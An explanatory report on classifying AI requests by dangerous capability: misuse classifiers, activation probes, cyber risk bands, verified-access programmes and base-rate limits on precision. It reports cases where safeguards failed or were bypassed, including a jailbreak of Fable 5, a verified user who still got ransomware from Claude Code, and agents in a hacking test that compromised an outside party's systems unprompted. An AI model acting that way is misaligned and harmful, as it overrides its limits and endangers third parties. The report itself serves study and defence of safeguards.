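# Can AI inference traffic be reliably sorted by the dangerous capability it exercises?

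## What it means to sort AI requests by capability

Inference is the work an AI model does to answer a request, and inference traffic is the stream of requests to a model in service. A request is one call to the model, including both the input and the answer. Most traffic is ordinary work on code, documents or homework, but a small share uses abilities that AI companies regard as dangerous, such as offensive hacking, weapons-relevant biology and autonomous research on AI itself. The companies try to identify that share so they can block, investigate or count it. Their main tool is the classifier, an automated system that assigns a label or a risk score to a piece of traffic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares a classifier to the part of an email filter that labels messages as spam. Sorting AI requests involves several questions that people often confuse, whereas spam filtering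 involves only one.

### One request, four labels

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that could come from almost any software company: "Scan this private Python codebase for potential OWASP Top 10 security vulnerabilities". The OWASP Top 10 is a standard list of common weaknesses in web software.

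The topic of this request is cybersecurity. Topic is the easiest label to assign and the least informative, because the same label covers a student's question about a famous old bug and a request for ransomware. Anthropic faced the same difficulty with nuclear physics, where the classifier it built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration had to separate discussion of weapons development from discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

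A capability label describes the task that a request sets the model, and it can change while the topic and most of the wording stay the same. Linder and colleagues show this by varying a request to scan a codebase for vulnerabilities, which exercises the capability of vulnerability discovery. If the user asks only for syntax errors, the answer is of no use to an attacker. The vulnerability scan contributes a little to a possible attack. If the user adds a sentence asking for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), the model does the main technical work. If a further sentence tells it to find targets through the device search engine Shodan and run the exploit against them, the model carries out nearly the whole attack.

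The capability a request exercises can also depend on things outside its wording. In its published rules for the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic treats finding flaws as low-risk if other models or tools can already find them. It aims to block "high-uplift" finding, which means finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. The request to scan a codebase could fall into either category, depending on the code that comes with it, and its category can change when a competitor releases a model that is better at finding flaws.

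Intent is also hard to judge. Someone asking about a "private" codebase may own it or may have stolen it, and anyone can claim a legitimate purpose. Linder and colleagues compared two requests for identical actions: search a company's cloud storage for files with names like "password", download them and clear the logs. Only the opening lines differed, but three leading models refused one version and complied with the other. In effect, those models were sorting by stated intent, which is the part an attacker can change most easily. Linder and colleagues conclude that true intent "cannot be reliably deduced in general" from the request, and they base their own scheme on technical content. OpenAI made a related change with GPT-5, training the model to keep its output safe instead of making a yes-or-no judgement about the user's intent.

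The eventual harm is even further removed from the request. The scan could lead the owner to patch the flaw or help a thief break in, and the request doesn't show which will happen. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) makes the same point about surveillance software, where a model has no way of determining what happens to its output. Harm can also occur without a malicious user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats unauthorised action by the model itself as a separate source of harm, and refers to an incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test compromised a third party's systems, although nobody had asked them to attack an outsider.

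Capability is more specific than topic and easier to observe than intent or harm, which is much of its appeal as a basis for sorting. But a system can do well on one label and badly on another. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) found that their monitor caught harmful requests more often than harmful help from the model. They warn that detecting harmful intent does not show that a monitor can identify harmful assistance.

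Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six AI models rate queries as safe, unsafe or dual-use (able to serve both legitimate and harmful ends). On queries about violence, crime and similar matters, every judge rated fewer than a tenth as safe. On queries about automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, the share rated dual-use ranged from 14% to 59% across judges. The judges were mostly small or older models, so newer ones may agree more. The disagreement is still informative because it arose on the queries that are hardest to classify from their wording alone.

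### What a provider can label

The input gives a provider only the user's wording and any attached files. The answer also shows what the model supplied, which may be nothing, since a model can refuse a request for a computer worm. In the codebase example, only the answer shows whether the flaws were shallow or deep. Alfano and colleagues at the AI company Reflection AI use a smaller unit than the request. They split conversations into chunks that each hold one distinct request, action or explanation. Monitors trained on labelled chunks were better at locating the harm, while monitors trained on one label per conversation were better at detecting that a conversation contained harm.

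A session is a series of requests in one conversation or one agent run. The median session in Alfano and colleagues' test data was about 19,000 tokens (word fragments) long, and the longest was 221,000. One of their synthetic examples begins with a user who resumes a "billing offboarding run" and asks for an inventory of what will be removed. Several steps later, the user tells the model to overwrite a billing ledger with random bytes so that nobody can recover it. The inventory request might look like routine housekeeping until the user gives that later instruction.

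By looking at a whole account, a provider can see patterns across sessions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company may act against repeated attempts to chain exploits together or do large-scale vulnerability research. This wider view matters most against decomposition, the splitting of a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable alone. But a business that builds an app on OpenAI's models may send many end users' traffic through one account. The business can attach an identifier for each user, which lets OpenAI act against one without cutting off the rest. Some requests arrive with no lasting conversation identifier, and OpenAI's monitor for misbehaving agents cannot connect these into a full sequence. A provider can judge requests together only if they form a linkable group, meaning it can tell that they come from the same source. That group may be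 smaller or larger than one person's activity.

At the level of an organisation, a provider can correlate many accounts and notice, for instance, that someone is using stolen credentials, but only if it has stored the data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction and immediately discarding it is not enough. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for this reason, then designed an alternative for businesses that could not accept it. These customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage, while Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send flags to the customer's staff. The staff know who had permission to do what, which Anthropic usually does not, but Anthropic's own investigators may never look at the case.

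### Where the sorting happens

Models are trained to refuse some requests, and separate checks then run on the input and the answer. OpenAI uses two tiers of checks. A fast classifier picks out conversations on biological, chemical or cybersecurity topics, and a slower reasoning model places each answer in a taxonomy of threats and blocks those in the high-risk parts. The second tier's categories are much closer to capabilities than the first tier's topics are. Instead of blocking, Anthropic can also add instructions to the model's system prompt when a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

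Activation probes are small classifiers that use a model's activations rather than text. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes each token, and they carry information about the content it is handling. A probe turns them into a harm score. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built has about 350,000 parameters and monitors Beam, a model with 501 billion. It reuses computation Beam has already done, so it barely slows the output. With 64 simultaneous users and one extra processor for the probe, output speed fell by 0.6%. Because the probe scores every token, it can also flag harmful content before an answer is finished. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, cites earlier work in which probes often detected problems sooner and more efficiently than classifiers that read text. At OpenAI, when such a probe flags an answer,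 the answer pauses while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful.

Slower review happens after the answer has been sent. It can't stop that answer, but it can use more context and methods that need more computation. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. It also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for signs of misuse across an account. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, classifies inputs and outputs by category and severity, and looks for recurring content or behaviour.

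Human investigators handle the most serious cases. Anthropic's investigators compare an account's activity with typical usage, check it against outside threat reports and watch hacker forums. In a statement reported by Gizmodo, OpenAI likewise emphasized "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". Evidence from outside the traffic may help investigators establish intent, and sometimes harm.

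### Counting the mistakes

Four measures describe how well a classifier does, and a small test makes them concrete. Alfano and colleagues ran their probe on 1,000 harmful requests about known attack techniques and 750 benign requests about cybersecurity. Their published rates give these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 787 | 213 | 1,000 |
| Benign requests | 43 | 707 | 750 |
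| Total | 830 | 920 | 1,750 |

Recall is the share of in-scope traffic that the classifier flags, in this test 787 of 1,000, or 78.7%. The false-positive rate is the share of out-of-scope traffic that it flags, here 43 of 750, or 5.7%. Precision is the share of flagged traffic that is in scope, here 787 of 830, or 94.8%. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is in scope, here 1,000 of 1,750, or 57%.

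A classifier of this kind scores each request, and its operators choose the threshold above which it flags one. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but also lowers recall. At a stricter threshold, the same probe flagged only 15 of the benign requests, but it caught 676 of the harmful ones instead of 787. Precision also depends on the base rate, and the 57% reflects the mix of harmful and benign requests that the researchers put in the test. Harmful requests are far rarer in live traffic, so precision there would be much lower.

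All of these figures depend on having correct labels. In the main test set of Alfano and colleagues, an AI judge assigns the labels by answering a fixed series of policy questions. If the judge's uncertainty leads to conflicting outcomes, the chunk is left unlabeled and excluded from the evaluation. The scores therefore cover cases with a fairly clear answer, but unclear cases are a large part of the problem in a dual-use field.

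### What the label is for

How much a mistake matters depends on what the company does with the label. A company that blocks requests in real time has to act before the answer reaches the user, and it cannot undo a miss. Where the possible harm is severe, it may accept many false positives. Anthropic does this deliberately with a safety margin, a band of probably benign requests that its classifiers block so that they miss fewer harmful ones. It made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. A fallback, which sends the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, makes each false positive less disruptive. False positives are harder to tolerate in a long agent run, because there are many chances for error and one false flag can interrupt the run. For that reason, Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by the share of whole benign sessions that are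 flagged.

When a label only opens an investigation, an error about a single request does less harm, because a further check comes before any penalty. OpenAI may pass accounts that reach a risk threshold to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to people. Missing one request is also less serious, since someone who keeps trying gives the system more chances to catch them. Precision matters a great deal by the time a case reaches a person, because reviewers have limited hours and reading a customer's conversations is an intrusion. A mistaken ban does more damage than a mistaken refusal, and OpenAI concedes that enforcement by account is "a coarse tool" in a dual-use field.

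Verified access loosens blocks for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. The boundaries between neighbouring categories matter most here. Applicants to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program can ask it to adjust the blocks on high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but not those on prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. If a verified tester's work is misclassified as prohibited, the tester stays blocked. A provider that approves the wrong organisation, or misses that a thief has taken over an approved account, opens a whole category to the wrong user for as long as the access lasts. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the share of proof-of-concept exploit tasks that the model completed rose from 2.4% to 92% under Daybreak Blue, an access tier for defenders.

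Individual mistakes matter less in measurement than in any of these other uses. Nobody loses access over a wrong label in a survey, and a company that knows its classifier's error rates can correct the total for them. The company must know those rates for the traffic it is counting, and they must stay stable, or a change in the classifier will look like a change in use. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs from GPT-5.4 Thinking would comply with its harassment policy before any other safeguard acted. That is about one violating output in 2,100, so a slight drift in the labelling would change the estimate.

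## Why the same request can be benign or dangerous

A classifier learns from examples labelled by people, or by a model following people's rules. If two experts would apply those rules to the same request and reach different answers, more examples alone won't settle which answer is right. In cybersecurity, enough of the rules are public to examine. They work fairly well for plainly harmful and plainly harmless tasks, but a great deal of ordinary professional work falls between the two, and its legitimacy depends on facts that the request rarely contains.

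### Anthropic's four cyber bands

Anthropic trains the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 to sort cyber requests into four bands.

| Band | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging power or water systems; tampering with logs | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to test it); developing exploits; moving from one compromised machine to the next | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
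| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging; managing patches; reverse-engineering malware | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

The outer bands are easier to learn. Some closely related tasks fall at opposite ends of the scale, but the difference is visible in the request or the answer. For example, analysing logs and taking malware apart are benign, while tampering with logs and debugging malware for its author are prohibited.

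Even the prohibited band rests on a judgement about who benefits more on average. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading detection tools and moving data out of a network, but it prohibits help with both because attackers gain far more from it than defenders do. A classifier can apply that rule without knowing who is asking, though it will turn away some defenders.

No such shortcut exists for the high-risk band, because a good security test imitates a real attack. A hired tester breaks in, gains higher privileges and moves between machines, as an intruder would. Anthropic says the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A tester's authority comes from an agreement with the system's owner, but a model receives at most the user's account of that agreement, and anyone can write one. Context also matters in the low-risk band. Listing the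 servers that a company exposes to the internet is routine for its own staff, but it is also an early step in planning a break-in.

A request's target can be as hard to establish as its user. Anthropic treats security assessments of industrial control systems, telephone networks and payment systems as high-risk because of what those systems do. Some requests make the target obvious, for example by naming a protocol that only industrial equipment uses, but others may give only a network address.

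Anthropic avoids the problem on Fable 5 by blocking the whole high-risk band, so the classifier has to recognise penetration testing without having to determine which testers are legitimate.

### Scoring the content instead of the user

In February 2026, Linder and colleagues, most of them at the AI security company Irregular, published a content-based framework that rates each request on five dimensions without considering who is asking. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* describes this as a shift from asking only whether a request is offensive to comparing its value to attackers with its value to defenders.

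Linder and colleagues estimate an answer's value to an attacker from how much it raises the chance of completing an attack and how much harm that attack would do. The increase in the chance of success depends on how much of the work the model does and how much expertise that work needs. Because one answer could serve several attacks, an assessor can average over them or take the worst case. The estimate of defensive value combines the benefit of an answer with how often legitimate users need one like it.

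Linder and colleagues measure harm for a single answer and benefit across all users, because a small fraction of attacks causes most of the harm, while defensive value builds up across many ordinary users.

The table applies the five dimensions to the earlier request to search a company's cloud storage for files with names like "password", download them and clear the logs.

| Dimension | What it measures | Experts' rating of the request |
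|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | The share of an attack's work that the model would do | Meaningful: the model carries out core steps of stealing credentials |
| Offensive Risk | The likelihood and severity of harm if the user is an attacker | Medium: stolen secrets could open further systems |
| Technical Complexity | The expertise that the answer demonstrates | Low to moderate: the steps are standard cloud operations |
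| Defensive Benefit | How far the answer could improve the user's defences | Limited, without further context |
| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often such a request arises in legitimate work | Low: defenders rarely search this broadly and then clear logs |

These ratings stay the same whatever opening lines the user adds, which removes the inconsistency that Linder and colleagues found in three leading models. The framework can also separate requests that older schemes treat as identical. Suppose one user asks how to make a script run at every Windows login, and another asks how to make software load whenever a Cisco Meraki network device starts up. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, puts both under the same heading. Linder and colleagues rate the Windows request as low-risk, simple and quite common, and the Cisco request as medium-risk, expert-level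 and quite uncommon.

Ratings alone don't determine whether a model should answer, so an organisation also needs a policy. Linder and colleagues offer three examples without recommending any. The strictest allows only requests with low Offensive Risk and at least moderate Defensive Benefit. It refuses the cloud-storage request, but it also refuses a request to review the settings of a company's domain-name system and suggest standard protections, because the experts rated that request medium risk. The most permissive policy allows the review, and it is the only one of the three to allow a request to stop a monitoring system from raising alerts about certain data transfers outside business hours.

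Technical Complexity is particularly hard to write policy for because a more expert answer gives more help to both unskilled attackers and understaffed defenders, for the same reason. The framework makes this trade-off explicit but leaves the organisation to decide how to weigh it.

Ignoring the user also has a drawback. An investigator responding to a break-in might occasionally have good reason to make the cloud-storage request, but would get the same answer as the thief. Expected Frequency is a weak indicator of intent, since rare requests are somewhat more likely to be malicious. But plenty of legitimate work is also rare, such as renewing certificates and handling emergencies.

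### How far experts agree

Linder and colleagues developed the framework through argument and counterexamples. Cybersecurity experts wrote benign, dual-use and malicious prompts and labelled them while ignoring stated intent. They then looked for pairs of prompts with identical labels that a reasonable policy might treat differently, and revised the dimensions to separate them until they found no obvious counterexample. Linder and colleagues describe the result as a "structured synthesis of expert judgment", not an objective measurement. They leave automatic labelling to future work, so they do not yet show that a classifier can reproduce the experts' ratings.

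Linder and colleagues describe in words how much the experts agreed, which varied by dimension. Experts disagreed only slightly about Offensive Action Contribution. On Technical Complexity, experts split over a request to extract data from NTDS.dit, a Windows file that holds an organisation's password data. Some thought the task needed one to three years of experience, others three to ten. The researchers call labelling Expected Frequency "highly subjective", because experts judge by the organisations where they have worked, and recommend combining several people's labels for each prompt.

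This pattern makes sense because an answer largely shows how much of an attack it performs, but not how many legitimate users would ask for it. Linder and colleagues suggest basing the measure of legitimate use on collected data. A provider has the traffic to do this, but it would first need to know which requests were legitimate. Traffic from users it has already checked might help, although those users may not be typical.

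The number of levels also affects agreement. The paper uses four or five levels for each dimension, which makes 1,600 possible combinations, while Irregular's shorter account uses three, which makes 243. Experts would probably agree more often on the coarser scale, but it would also merge some requests that the finer one separates. Replacing the experts with AI judges does not remove the disagreement, because the judges that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested differed widely on which queries were dual-use.

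### When the label changes and the request does not

Even if experts all agreed on a label today, it could be wrong next year, as Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreak severity illustrates. One of the scale's four axes, capability gain, measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Anthropic applies the scale to Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021.

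The same model behaviour can receive different severity ratings at different times, because a jailbreak's rating depends on what it adds to attackers' existing capabilities. Suppose a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell when, Anthropic assumes, no other tool or model could. The jailbreak would have given attackers something new, and its severity rating would reflect that. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects it, so the jailbreak gets the lowest rating on the scale.

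Anthropic's rule against high-uplift vulnerability finding follows the same logic. Once many models can find a flaw, Anthropic considers it beneficial to let Fable find and fix it too, because defenders gain more than attackers from knowing about it. The policy is sensible but hard for a classifier to apply, because the classifier would have to estimate how hard a flaw is to find, perhaps before the model has found it, and compare that with the abilities of other companies' models. Training examples would go out of date whenever those models improved.

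Linder and colleagues avoid this by tying Technical Complexity to human experience. They define an expert-level task as one that requires about ten years or more in the field, however easily a model can do it. The label therefore stays the same as models improve, but it becomes a poorer guide to what an attacker gains. If a freely available model can already do the expert's work, another model that can do it adds little danger. As a possible extension, Linder and colleagues propose measuring the gap between the user's ability and the expertise in the answer. This would better reflect what an attacker gains, but it would again require information about the user.

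Providers also change which requests they treat as benign. The Fable 5 rules place malware reverse engineering in the benign band. But in October 2026, an early version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) warned that classifiers on its general models might interrupt malware analysis, and told professionals whose work was blocked to apply for special access. The two documents cover different sets of models, and malware analysis can include more than reverse engineering. Still, a classifier trained on one set of rules would need new labels before it could enforce the other.

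### The same problem in biology

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of beneficial work that involves making something dangerous. Producing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with a step in either project could resemble one from someone trying to do harm. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers exploit this resemblance by presenting dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

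The possible harm is also greater, so Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Blocked queries fell back to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Over the following weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate allowed content from safeguarded content. It described benign uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. A question about a blood test that would have triggered a fallback at launch could now get an answer from Fable 5.

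The improvement was mainly in everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic described Fable 5 as not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Better rules had helped the classifier distinguish patients from virologists, but Anthropic turned to checking users to determine which virologists had legitimate projects.

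### Supplying the missing context

Verified access is the main way to address missing context, because the provider finds out in advance who is asking. In the simplest version, described in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is available only through trusted access programmes. The same request can therefore get a different response depending on who sends it.

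Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers of cyber access in October 2026. OpenAI has two, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, which replaced its earlier Trusted Access for Cyber.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main work it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported vulnerabilities |
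| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking that patches work |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research |

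The checks become stricter with each tier. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), individuals applying for Defense Access need government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number, and attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys (the credentials that let software call the model) at least every seven days. These security controls make it harder for a thief to use an approved account.

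For Red Team Access, organisations must also attest to background checks and control over the devices staff use. A testing firm must show accreditation, a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability, or similar proof of its work. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

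OpenAI may ask an applicant about its cybersecurity capabilities, the work it wants to do and the account it will use. It also considers whether the applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. Daybreak is off by default even after approval. An administrator must enable it for particular people or projects, and it must then be on for the request itself. OpenAI can therefore tell that the user regards the request as security work, which the wording may not show.

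The level of access also depends on the model. With Daybreak Blue, GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer security requests, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Daybreak Red. A verified defender could therefore get different answers to the same request from the two models. Similarly, OpenAI said that ordinary verified access in its earlier programme covered defensive work such as malware analysis, while authorised offensive testing was meant for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate model with stronger verification.

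In all three tiers, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, though a careful attacker would leave the intent out. OpenAI keeps some safeguards even under Daybreak Red and forbids dual-use work that is malicious or exceeds the user's authorisation.

These checks establish who the user is much better than what the user is authorized to do in a particular case. Anthropic relies on an in-house team's confirmation that each test has approval, and OpenAI makes users responsible for staying within scope. A verified tester who attacks a system outside the contract can send the same requests as one who stays within it. Anthropic narrows the gap somewhat by requiring separate approval for work on customers' systems, and OpenAI does not let approved users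 extend Daybreak to their own customers.

In the life sciences, both companies rely more on institutions. In August 2026 Anthropic was working with the US government on access to its Mythos-class models for life sciences professionals. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives them Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. OpenAI requires applicants to have a verifiable identity, a link to an organisation and authority to apply on its behalf, and uses this information to distinguish well-governed users from those without a legitimate scientific need. Its Life Science Research Special Access Program serves selected institutions with existing OpenAI service agreements. The program's review covers biosafety and security controls, which a request for help with an experiment does not directly show. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high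 friction" for some legitimate researchers.

### Objections to verified access

./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes an engineer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to look for easy security improvements in a product they controlled. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer made several common complaints about having to wait days for an exemption, hand over an identity document and give up data protections to get permission to secure their own service.

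In October, Anthropic aimed to reply to applicants within seven business days. Its current target for Defense Access, the lowest tier, is two days, which is still a long time in the middle of an attack. The target for Red Team Access is two weeks, but reviews have taken longer because of high demand. Specialized Access has no target.

Anthropic says that Persona, an outside verification company, holds the images of identity documents, and that Anthropic does not use identity data to train its models. Anthropic can still view the records through Persona when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. Techzine noted that the data from Claude's general identity checks for consumers may include "facial geometry templates", which some jurisdictions treat as biometric data. Having a second company keep the scan may not reassure someone who is wary of handing over a passport.

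Anthropic requires data retention in the cyber programme so that it can watch for misuse, but organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work. The engineer's point about retention is therefore only partly right. Organisations without an exemption must accept retention until Anthropic makes its customer-held storage generally available, and that could be reason enough for a small company with valuable source code not to apply.

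Keeping records has a stronger justification here than in ordinary use. An identity check at the start can't reveal what the user will do afterwards. A red-teamer's blog post, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), compares the cyber programme with banks' checks on their customers. Banks verify a customer's identity, but they also establish what normal activity looks like for that customer and watch for departures from it. An AI company would find this monitoring much harder if it deleted its records immediately.

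The formal requirements also favour established organisations over small defenders. Anthropic lets individual researchers, bug hunters and open-source maintainers apply only for Defense Access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can apply for Red Team Access only if it has been in business for at least a year and employs at least two testers with offensive security certificates. OpenAI likewise does not accept applications from individuals for Daybreak Red, though it has made some exceptions.

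Anthropic may reject other applicants for reasons unrelated to their skill. It considers an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to share its access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It expects to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake.

The engineer's broadest objection is that criminals can avoid the whole process by using models without safeguards. The engineer eventually used GLM 5.3, a model with freely available weights, to demonstrate the flaw, fix it and verify the repair. By Anthropic's own reasoning about capability gain, blocking a task protects nobody if any attacker can do it with another tool. The example supports that conclusion for this flaw, but it doesn't show that freely available models could find the most difficult vulnerabilities,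 the ones Anthropic most wants to control.

Verification can also admit people without adequately limiting what they do. The red-teamer who made the banking comparison was approved in April 2026, a few days after applying. The approval covered dual-use work and excluded ransomware, but Claude Code wrote ransomware anyway. This is one person's account of an earlier, single-tier programme and an older model, Opus 4.7, but the failure occurred after the user had passed the identity check. An approved user's requests still need to be sorted by whether the user's tier permits them. Anthropic warns that its current safeguards may also block work that a user's tier allows.

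## The error rates a classifier would need

Even if experts agreed on every label, a classifier that applied their rules almost perfectly could still raise mostly false alarms, because a small error rate across so much ordinary traffic produces many mistakes. The error rate it would need depends on how rare dangerous requests are and what the provider does with a flag.

### From error rates to precision

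Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The classifier correctly flags a share rb of all traffic and wrongly flags a share f(1 − b), so Bayes' rule gives:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

A hypothetical provider receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is in scope. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so each day it catches 950 of the 1,000 in-scope requests and wrongly flags about 100,000 others. Its precision is 0.94%, meaning that about 99 of every 100 flags are false.

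Better recall would hardly help. A classifier that caught all 1,000 would still have a precision of about 1%, while cutting f to 0.01% would raise precision to 8.7%. To find the f that a given precision requires, one can use an identity that Chouldechova published in 2017 and that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out:

f = r × b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision

For half the alarms to be true, the last term equals 1 and f has to be about 1 in 105,000. For nine in ten to be true, f has to be about 1 in 947,000.

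*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, expresses the same requirement as a ratio, r/f. At a base rate of 1%, a tool must be 99 times more likely to flag a true case than a false one for half its flags to be right. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the ratio must be about 100,000, and the hypothetical classifier's ratio is only 950.

The argument goes back to work on intrusion detection, the search for break-ins in computer logs. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins. Each break-in affects about ten records, so Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events. Even if a detector caught every break-in, it could raise only about one false alarm per 100,000 events for two-thirds of its alarms to be true.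 At one per 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be true. One person might just manage to check 100 alarms a day, but Axelsson expected that person to stop bothering. Studies of plant operators suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, so requiring only half of a detector's alarms to be true is a lenient standard.

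In 1999 Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach the required false-alarm rate while still catching at least half of the break-ins. The longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared that rate with published test results. The best systems came close, but several had rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Axelsson also suspected that one major test was too easy, because its designers had varied the attacks between training and testing but not the ordinary traffic.

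### How rare the traffic is

The invented base rate matters a great deal, as the table shows for the same classifier.

| Base rate | Precision with r = 95% and f = 0.1% | f needed for half the alarms to be true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 1 in 1,050 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.7% | 1 in 10,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.94% | 1 in 105,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 1 in 1,050,000 |

AI companies publish very few base rates for dangerous capabilities, so it is hard to know which row applies. The closest figures are flag rates, which include false alarms and leave out misses. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic estimated that its restrictions on using Fable 5 for frontier AI development would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. This was a forecast of how often it would intervene, and Anthropic later withdrew the policy. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that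 Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Anthropic elsewhere describes this figure as a refusal rate on "harmless queries", but production traffic may also include harmful ones.

The base rate cannot exceed the flag rate divided by recall. If the weapons classifiers caught 95% of in-scope traffic, at most about 1 request in 1,900 was in scope. The true figure could be a thousand times smaller. Because the base rate is unknown, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that act as monitors, calculates precision from an assumed base rate instead of the proportions in its test set.

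Showing that a classifier has reached a very low f also takes a lot of data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured refusals on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai and found an increase of 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Even if the classifiers had refused none of the 5,000, the true rate could still have been as high as 1 in 1,700, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that f is below 1 in 105,000 would take about 315,000 benign requests with no false alarms.

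### Hard and easy benign requests

The false-positive rate is an average over very different kinds of traffic. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, a study of harmful tasks split across accounts, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide benign traffic into requests that need the same capability as an attack and unrelated background requests. They let a defence block up to 1% of the first kind and 0.5% of the second, and average the two rates, weighted by each kind's share of benign traffic.

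If 1% of the invented provider's benign traffic were of the first kind, those limits would allow about 505,000 mistaken blocks a day. About 495,000 of them would fall on background traffic, despite its lower error rate. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* sensibly gave the most weight to false alarms on prompts unrelated to cybersecurity when choosing thresholds for its cyber-misuse classifiers.

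If the provider's classifier never flagged background traffic, it could wrongly flag about 1 in 1,050 of the difficult benign requests and still reach an overall rate of 1 in 105,000. This target is easier to meet, but it applies to dual-use work that experts themselves disagree about. In the test described earlier, the probe that Alfano and colleagues built flagged 5.7% of benign cybersecurity requests, about 60 times the target rate.

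A classifier tuned to miss fewer dangerous requests also tends to flag more benign ones. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. For the invented provider, raising recall from 95% to 99% would catch 40 more requests a day. If f doubled to 0.2% as a result, there would also be another 100,000 false alarms a day.

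### False alarms over a long session

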